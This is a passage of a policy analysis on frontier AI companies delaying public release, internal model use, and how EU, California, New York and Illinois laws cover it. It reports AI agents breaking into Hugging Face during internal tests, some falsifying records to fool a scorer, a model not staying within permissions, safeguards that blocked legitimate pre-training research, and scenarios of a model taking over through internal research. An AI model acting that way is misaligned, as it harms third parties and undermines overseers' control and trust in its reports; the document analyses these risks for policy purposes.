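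OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers would not have noticed any change, since the model had never been on sale. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it could still try to build a better-behaved model from it.

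### What continued inside the companies

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a model that remained useful to its developer while it was held back from the public. Anthropic's staff used it extensively in their daily work, and the company wrote in April that it was developing its next generation of general-access models. How much Mythos contributed is less clear. Employees reported a fourfold productivity gain, but Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Early users had credited it with several major research contributions, but most looked smaller when the company investigated. In a test by outside partners, Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished research project, while its predecessor rediscovered two. The testers thought the same work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week.

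Preparing a model for release can take staff away from other work. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A strict release rule might therefore slow development a little, though a large company can hire more people.

The Fable 5 order was the only government action among these cases known to have restricted a model's use inside the company that made it. It barred Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals from using the model, whatever they were using it for. A foreign safety researcher could not use the model to study its faults, while an American colleague could still use it to automate AI research. Nothing in the published accounts of the order suggests that it restricted training.

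The limits on GPT-5.6 affected OpenAI's internal work even less. While they were in force, the company was running the internal cyber tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

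## Does delaying release leave the public less time to respond?

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as normal for frontier companies to use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. A longer wait gives the makers of important software more time to fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. But everyone else spends longer judging AI by an older model, and then faces a bigger jump in capability when the new one is released.

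### Learning about AI by using it

Voters, teachers and judges mostly learn what AI can do by trying a chatbot or seeing AI change their work, since few of them read system cards. Independent researchers find a model's faults by testing it themselves, and schools and courts write their rules around the tools people already have. All these groups can adapt more easily to a series of small improvements than to one large one.

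OpenAI adopted this argument as policy. In the February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that releasing successively more powerful systems would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. He also expected the company to learn more about safety from gradual releases than from one large advance.

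OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes this "staged release", in which the company published increasingly capable versions instead of starting with the best one. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that the full GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Staged release also delays the full model, but it gives outsiders a weaker version to study while they wait. Most outsiders had no weaker version of Mythos to study until Fable 5 came out.

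*Beware delaying public deployment* adds that outside safety researchers can study a released model and use it to speed up their work, and other people can use it to weigh evidence or coordinate. The main risk it describes is that AI will improve faster than society can understand it and react.

*AI 2027* describes an extreme scenario. Most people first hear of Agent-4, the model that automates AI research, when a newspaper publishes a leaked memo in October 2027. Its successor is superintelligent by December, so the public has about two months to respond.

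People can accept the visibility argument without believing that AI that improves itself would cause an uncontrollable explosion. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, questions that prediction but still argues that a ban on uncontrolled AI research would deprive the public of an understanding of the technology and of the tools to defend against it.

A harder problem for the argument is that people often fail to notice progress in models they can already use. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), Shakeel Hashim observed that the length of software task the best public models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown fourfold in a year, from 41 minutes to almost three hours. Yet much of that year's debate was about whether AI progress was slowing down. Chatbots already answered ordinary questions well enough, and the biggest improvements were in coding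 agents, which most journalists and policymakers never used. Releasing a model gives the public a chance to learn what it can do, but doesn't ensure that they will.

Safeguards can hide a released model's abilities too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set of independent tests Fable 5 passed 22% and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed 24%. Fable 5's score is little evidence of what the underlying model can do, because Anthropic's safeguards interfered with the tests, and Anthropic can adjust those safeguards at any time. Howard predicted in 2023 that safety rules would leave the public with "a small window into the full model". Fable 5 fits that description fairly well, although it was still far better at programming than what its users had before.

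### How big was the gap in 2026?

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, contains the only published estimate of the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models that covers most of 2026. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research, so he has a stake in the answer, but his method is simple. He used a chart of the models' AECI scores in METR's November report to calculate the gap for each day from late February, when staff received an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they received a model that METR calls Model 4.

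The average gap was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 if the calculation treats Fable 5 as unavailable during its withdrawal in June. That looks like a small effect, but the withdrawal lasted only 19 days out of about seven months. To raise the average by 0.4 points, it must have widened the gap by 4 or 5 points on each of those days. (This is rough, because Brinton rounded his figures.)

The gap also varied widely. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 appeared on the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. If the gap was sometimes this narrow and still averaged 5, it must have been well above 5 at other times.

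Brinton's figure probably understates what the best-informed insiders knew, because METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and a small team will usually have had it earlier. But it overstates what the public was missing, since people without Mythos could still use rival companies' models. When Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public index, he found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Mowshowitz reports this in *Claude Mythos #3* and adds that Ryan Greenblatt doubts the comparison means much.

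AECI points and ECI points are not strictly interchangeable. Anthropic uses the same method as Epoch but includes non-public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce its scores. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may also optimise its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Brinton's 5 points are AECI points, so they may not equal 5 points on Epoch's scale.

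A single score also doesn't show which skills the public is missing. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult programming test, while the best public model in the comparison scored 57.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its lead was only 0.2 points. Programmers therefore lost far more by waiting for Mythos than chemistry students did, and programming matters more for automating AI research.

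Even with the same model, insiders can do more than the public. In an offhand estimate that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. No capability index would measure this difference.

### How a delay uses up response time

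If a company's models improve at a steady rate of $r$ points a year and the public gets each one $d$ years late, the gap is

$$G = r \times d$$

Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year. At that rate, a four-month delay produces a gap of 5 points. At 1.9 times that rate, METR's estimate of the recent pace, the same delay produces a gap of 9.5 points. Brinton's 5 points equal four months of progress at the old pace but only about two at the new one.

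To get from the gap to response time, suppose that a company's internal model reaches a level that would alarm people if they could see it, and that the truly dangerous level is $X$ points higher. The company gets there $X/r$ years later. If the danger begins inside the company and the public learns of the alarming model only on its release, the time left to respond is

$$R = \frac{X}{r} - d$$

The table takes 10 points as an invented value for $X$.

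| Delay before release | Response time at 15 points a year | Response time at 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2.2 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 days |
| 6 months | 2 months | None; the danger comes first |

A four-month delay uses up half the response time at the old pace and nearly all of it at the new one. A delay that did little harm in 2024 could therefore be a serious problem in 2027. The 30-day review in the June executive order is tolerable at the old pace but takes up a quarter of the response time at the new one. Legislatures rarely act within four months anyway, so the lost time matters most to officials who already have emergency powers, and to companies and citizens who can react without a new law.

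The result is different if the danger begins only when outsiders get the model, as with most cybercrime. The delay then postpones the danger and the public's discovery by the same amount, so the response time stays at $X/r$. If the company also announces what the model can do as soon as it knows, the response time grows to $X/r + d$. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview in April. Software makers learned of a dangerous skill while most attackers still couldn't use it, so each extra week of delay gave them another week to prepare.

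So delaying a release gives the public more time to prepare for misuse if the company is open about the model. If the company is not open about it, the delay leaves the public less time to respond to dangers that begin inside the company.

A fixed delay puts the public even further behind if AI research accelerates as some forecasters expect. *Model access for third parties*, another LessWrong post, takes figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, which wrote *AI 2027*. The model forecasts that in June 2028 the best internal AI will make software research 2.8 times as fast, while outsiders with a three-month lag will get a speed-up of about 2. By February 2029, insiders will get a speed-up of 84 and outsiders 9, or only 3.3 if the lag is six months. The post warns that these numbers probably overstate the disadvantage, since outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than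 software research. The forecast acceleration may also never happen, but under any fast exponential growth, the gap created by a three-month lag starts small and becomes much larger.

### What defenders gain from a delay

Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos Preview back. He wrote in April that if anyone with a credit card could use it, attackers would get "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", meaning ways to attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Defenders would have to repair every flaw, because an attacker may need only one that somebody forgot to fix.

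Outside testers confirmed that the model could help both sides. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the version Anthropic gave to partners completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier version completed it in 3 of 10.

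XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The model missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when it could also read the program's source code. The larger improvement with source code should favour defenders, because a company can always read its own code and an attacker often can't. Open-source software is the exception, since anyone can read its code.

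These results, together with the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic says Glasswing partners found, make a good case that early access helps defenders look for flaws. But they don't measure how many attacks were prevented or how much time defenders wasted on false alarms. According to R&D World, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate for any of its cyber benchmarks and had not compared Mythos with the conventional tools that already search code for errors. False alarms matter a lot here because Anthropic found that the bottleneck is checking and repairing flaws.

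The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) reports sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already launched, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Mozilla estimated in September that models with downloadable weights trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Access restrictions can also fail, and Nature's *Too dangerous to release* mentions reports that some people had already used Mythos without authorisation.

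Once attackers have an equivalent model, a company that keeps withholding its own mainly deprives the defenders it has not given access. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, which did not include most hospitals, small software firms and volunteer programmers. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly and said it would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployments. He also warned against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

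When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, there is another reason to delay release, however fast software can be repaired: a delay can be undone. This is a strong argument for waiting before publishing weights, which nobody can recall, and a weaker one for waiting before selling a service. But waiting also does some irreversible harm, because the public cannot get back the months in which it didn't know what was coming.

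### Release as help to rivals

A public model also helps the company's competitors, as recent benchmark results suggest, because they can copy it or use it for their own research.

PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve a model with downloadable weights by training it further. Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026. By August, Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% as part of Locus, a research system from a company called Intology. The benchmark's makers verified the Locus result and checked it for cheating. With more computing power, Locus also trained a set of models that together beat the official version of a small model, which human developers had tuned.

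An outside company could therefore get more AI research out of Anthropic's model than the model produced on its own. But the test involves small models, and a rival building a frontier model also needs a vast number of chips, which no released model can supply.

Releasing a model immediately lets the public see it sooner, but can still leave them less time to respond if it helps rivals and so raises $r$, the rate at which AI improves. In the earlier example, the danger is 10 points away, AI improves by 15 points a year, and the delay is four months. The danger arrives in eight months, so the delay leaves the public four months to respond. Immediate release would leave them less time than that only if it more than doubled the rate of progress. If the danger is instead 40 points away, it arrives in 32 months at the original rate, and the delay leaves 28 months to respond. Immediate release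 would then leave the public less time if it sped up progress by more than about 14%.

Seeing the latest model matters most when danger is near, and slowing competitors matters most when danger is far off. This calculation overstates the benefit of delay, because a rule that holds every model back for four months only postpones the help rivals get from those models.

Anthropic has tried to avoid the trade-off by releasing models that refuse to help competitors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz describes safeguards that cover biology, cyberattacks and frontier model development. He says they interrupt roughly 5% of ordinary requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that they stopped him from asking Fable 5 about its own system card.

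Such safeguards also hinder the independent researchers whose discoveries are part of the case for release. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, one researcher complained that Fable 5 blocked anything involving pre-training, even on toy models, while another had worked on similar small models for hours without trouble. Unpredictable blocks are a nuisance in themselves. The first researcher also stopped using Fable 5 for this work, fearing that it might secretly do the job badly.

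### Which danger, and how soon?

Whether a delay helps depends on the danger and the time horizon. The table shows the likely effect of delaying public release while internal use and training continue as before.

| Danger | Over weeks or months | Over years |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Delay helps, if defenders use the time | Unclear at first, later probably harmful |
| Loss of control over AI | Delay helps if the model would need wide release to do serious harm | Harmful once a model can do serious harm from inside the company |
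| Concentration of power | Slightly harmful | Harmful, and more so as the gap grows |

*Beware delaying public deployment* takes much the same view of misuse. It accepts that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because regular releases teach people which risks are real and equip more defenders. In the long run, the worst weapons may be ones that future superintelligent systems invent. Fixing today's software would then matter less than whether society had generally kept up with AI.

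The author also considers a strategy that would make delay useful for longer. A company could always hold its models back until publicly available models were just as capable, so that defenders were permanently ahead. This would cost a lot of revenue and take unusual discipline. If the company released a model early even once, or somebody stole one, the public would face the whole accumulated jump in capability when it was least prepared.

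Biological weapons may call for different treatment from cyberattacks. Developers can patch a program in days, while a vaccine takes far longer, so a short head start helps defenders less. But a model can refuse dangerous questions about biology without hindering many defenders, whereas defenders looking for software flaws ask much the same questions as attackers. A company can therefore release a model with its dangerous biological knowledge blocked at little loss to defenders, provided the block holds.

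Delaying release reduces the risk of losing control of a model if the model needs access to the public to take over, because keeping it inside the company denies it that easier route. A more capable model could take over through its work on AI research inside the company. Delay would then increase the risk, because it would mostly prevent outsiders from noticing. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to do this, though the Hugging Face attack fell well short of a takeover.

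Delaying release does the most harm by concentrating power, because a company with exclusive use of the best model gains from every extra week, whatever its intentions. The main complication is that release also shrinks the front-runner's lead, and a company with a comfortable lead has more room to slow down and be careful. Anyone who trusts the leading company more than its rivals might prefer to let it keep the advantage, but the public would have to decide whether to trust the particular people involved without seeing what they were building.

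### Could selected experts and officials stand in for the public?

A company could try to keep the benefits of delay and still inform society by giving a few trusted outsiders early access. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that this would probably miss most of the benefits of a full release. Evidence from 2026 is more favorable to early access, at least when outsiders use it for measurement.

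A few good testers with early access are more useful for measuring how fast AI is improving than a large number of casual users. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend in its tests. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic in models that no customer had used. Meanwhile, most people with access to public coding agents in 2025 had not noticed how good they were.

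The testers also have to be able to tell people what they found. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a respectable reason, and it extends the argument about helping rivals from models to knowledge. It also gives a company more reason to keep experts from sharing what they know as their information improves.

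Companies also choose partners for their own purposes. *Model access for third parties* notes that Project Glasswing was a list of organisations with critical software, and that good security alone would not have qualified anyone for it. AI safety researchers mostly had to wait for Fable 5. Its author had expected security to be the main obstacle to access, but the main obstacle was first the type of organisation and then, after the June directive, American citizenship. Outsiders who want to prepare for the next restricted model therefore can't easily predict what will qualify them.

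Access for officials raises a different problem. Unlike testers, governments can act on what they learn. But *Model access for third parties* expresses some worry about a government with much better access than its citizens, and the worry is reasonable because that government would also be among the few that benefit from the gap. In *AI 2027*, senior officials know about the acceleration but do not act effectively. Elected officials find it hard to impose costs on a popular industry when voters have seen no reason to do so.

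*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that companies open their internal models to competitors and possibly to trusted investigators such as METR. With that access, safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems in the OpenAI prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, and they would be hard to silence. But they would also get the most useful research tool in the industry, which supporters of delay want to keep from them.

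Even a well-chosen group with early access will try far fewer things than the public would. Its members can warn the public, but they can't adapt on its behalf, for example by changing how a school sets exams or how a family checks that a phone call is genuine.

This question became more pressing in late 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option is to offer their abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

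The public would then see some of what the models produced, such as the proofs that unreleased systems at both companies reportedly helped to write, but never the models themselves. Such results show what a model can do but not its faults, as with the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Without releases, outsiders would also no longer catch up at regular intervals, and $d$, the delay in the response-time formula, would no longer have an upper limit.

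## What do current laws require for systems used only inside a company?

A company that never released its best model would still have some legal duties. California's SB 53 already applies to internal use, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act probably also applies to some internal use, though its wording is ambiguous. All four laws rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves, and none requires a company to get approval before its staff start using a model.

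### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act distinguishes a *model* from an *AI system*, which is a model plus what people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. *Placing on the market* means supplying a model or system commercially in the EU for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, including "for own use". If a company's staff in Paris start using its new coding agent, the company has put a system into service, even if no customer sees it.

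However, the Act's duties for frontier models refer only to placing on the market. Pistillo, whose analysis Kwon and Casper follow, argues that these duties can still apply to internal use, based on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Engineers usually use a model through a system that can read code, run programs and call other tools, so on this reading the Act covers most models in serious internal use.

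A company's lawyers could reply that recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. They could also point to another part of Recital 97, which excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Whether this exception covers AI research automation is debatable. A regulator might argue that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to supplying it. The company might answer that its engineers would have built the product anyway, only more slowly, though that answer gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

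The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is for projects such as training a model to misbehave in order to study it, and that using AI to speed up work on a commercial model doesn't qualify. Another clause excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A company could claim that a model helping to build its successor is doing this kind of development. But the clause covers only the successor, which nobody is using yet, and not the model being used to build it.

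Where a company uses a model may matter more than any of these arguments. The definition covers a company's own use in the EU, so a model that only engineers in San Francisco use may fall outside the Act altogether.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must reassess a model if, for example, they give it new tools or much more computing power. Repeated assessment suits internal use better than a single test before release, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether a change is large enough to require reassessment.

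Signatories also write a Safety and Security Framework, which outlines how they manage risk, and a Model Report, which gives detailed test results. The Model Report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly the general framework and reports of serious incidents. The European Commission can request further documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the company. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but this doesn't deter a company that uses its model only in-house.

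### California's public and confidential reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it.

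Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle these risks. It must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use, including the possibility that a model evades oversight. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes the commitments partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

The law's public transparency report and its confidential summary of internal-use risk differ in almost every respect.

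| | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Every frontier developer, with extra content from large ones | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Giving third parties a new or substantially modified model to use | Any assessment the company makes of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Deadline | Before release or at the same time | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
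| Content | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A summary of the assessment, with no required minimum |
| Readers | Everyone, though the company may redact it | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services who need to know |

The transparency report is due even if only a few customers get the model. SB 53 therefore treats an arrangement like Project Glasswing as a release, but it doesn't count access given to outsiders mainly so they can test the model. For a model that no outsider uses, the confidential summary is the only regular report the state receives.

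An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use reports public. Transformer reports that lawmakers dropped this provision after fierce opposition from companies. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists other concessions, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

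One AI science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services reviews the summaries. The adviser can alert the state's attorney general, who can sue a large developer that fails to file, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company could truthfully report a grave danger without violating SB 53, which gives the state no power to make the company stop using the model.

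Reports from employees are one of the few ways the state could learn that a summary was wrong. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It adds no protection for talking to the press. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on suspicion, tips and news reports.

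*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace review with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. The reviewers value the law mainly because it can produce evidence for later policy. They also want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

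More than a year after the governor signed SB 53, the reviewers still considered basic questions unsettled, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Several contributors now have a stake in the answers. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI.

The critics read SB 53 more accurately on verification. The law lets the state punish false statements but gives it no right to inspect an unreleased model or demand the test results behind a summary, so officials mostly depend on others to expose false statements.

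### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both laws copy most of SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk.

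| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the company sets | Every three months, or as the regulator agrees | Every three months, or as the regulator agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
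| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement covers development as well as release, but it is easy to meet. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and doesn't have to list the company's models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its share of the regulator's costs.

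The law also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It would not cover a model that a company uses only in California, though it might apply if one employee used the model from a Manhattan office.

New York's biggest advance is a new office in its Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. The office could specify what an internal-use summary must contain, or require more reports, without waiting for the legislature. It is also allowed to share the summaries with other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly lets officials pass on incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, however, has no whistleblower protections of its own.

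Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Developers in California and New York must describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the section containing both the framework and the internal-use summaries, so an auditor could check whether a company made the assessments it promised before using a model extensively in-house. The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

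The company chooses and pays its auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The company may also require the auditor to read documents on company premises without taking notes. A more basic limitation is that the audit tests compliance rather than safety, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that the state laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety practices.

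### Which gaps remain?

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws and bills they studied: unclear scope, compliance checks that don't keep up with changing systems, and a lack of information. They wrote in January 2026, six months before Illinois acted.

The scope of the state laws is unclear partly because they don't define "extensively". Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's framework must cover the decision to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The word could refer to the number of users, the number of months, or how much the company relies on the model's work. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. New York's regulator could define it by rule.

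This matters less for the quarterly summaries than Kwon and Casper suggest, because companies must summarize any assessment of internal-use risk, however limited the use. The weakness of that duty is that the company decides what to assess. Legislators would also have trouble writing a good definition, since a model that helps to build its successor is both a working tool and part of a research project. A definition that is too strict would make ordinary experiments a compliance problem, while one that is too loose would let companies call almost anything research.

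The compliance gap arises because internal models can change continuously. Companies release customer-facing products in versions, partly because customers need them to work consistently. Inside a company, engineers might assess a model in January, spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to other agents, and have a substantially more capable system by March. Each change might be too small to meet the company's own definition of a substantial modification. Engineers can also split one model into several variants that develop differently.

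Later laws have done little about this. Illinois kept the three-month schedule and company-defined triggers. Its audits are annual, so an auditor could notice that a company had ignored its own triggers, but not until months later.

The third gap, missing information, has narrowed the most. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: a regulator can't demand information from a company until it knows the law covers that company, but it needs the information to find out. Registration in New York and Illinois solves this for large developers, and Illinois's auditors will be able to examine the information behind the summaries. But neither state requires companies to list their unreleased models, so a regulator may know that a company exists but not which models to ask about.

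### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI policy lawyer Mackenzie Arnold wrote that the attack "(seemingly)" would not qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. Only SB 53 was in force, but all three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
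- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't fall under the categories that require death or injury. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the definition of catastrophic risk includes, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

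The remaining issue is deception, where Arnold sensibly hedges with "seemingly." OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke the agents into deceiving the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. Some agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but METR found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report the incident, but the company would have had a respectable argument against reporting it.

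The 15-day deadline would have made little difference in this case because OpenAI quickly announced its role. An earlier report would have been more useful. If California had given OpenAI 15 days to report the warning signs its staff had noticed by 26 May, officials would have known by 10 June, a month before the attack. Such warning signs are unlikely to count under the current definition because they have not yet hurt anyone.

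California's legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. A high threshold could keep a small office from being overwhelmed by reports of trivial misbehaviour. But the public learns even less than the office does, because SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and requires only an anonymised yearly overview, starting in 2027. That overview may contain little if an attack as serious as this one falls below the threshold.

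### Federal bills

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 created only a voluntary process. The most relevant bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In November 2026, Carnegie's review described the federal government as still struggling with how to regulate frontier AI, and offered California's experience as evidence for a future national policy.

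The bill would give officials much deeper access than any of the state laws. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Evaluators would look for scheming and the potential for loss of control, both of which can arise before release.

The bill's main penalty, however, would apply only at release. The bill would prohibit a developer that did not comply from deploying its model, and defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would not affect a system that never left the company. A developer could refuse to cooperate and keep using its model for research. Officials would also have to know which developer to ask.

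A federal law could add to state oversight or weaken it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, even as bills similar to SB 53 have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Where federal law overlaps with state law without overriding it, California, New York and Illinois would let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York would still get copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included comparable independent audits. Congress could override that condition too. If it adopted SB 53 as the single national standard before 2028, Illinois's audit requirement would end before any audit had begun.

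## Can outsiders oversee unreleased systems through disclosure and inspection?

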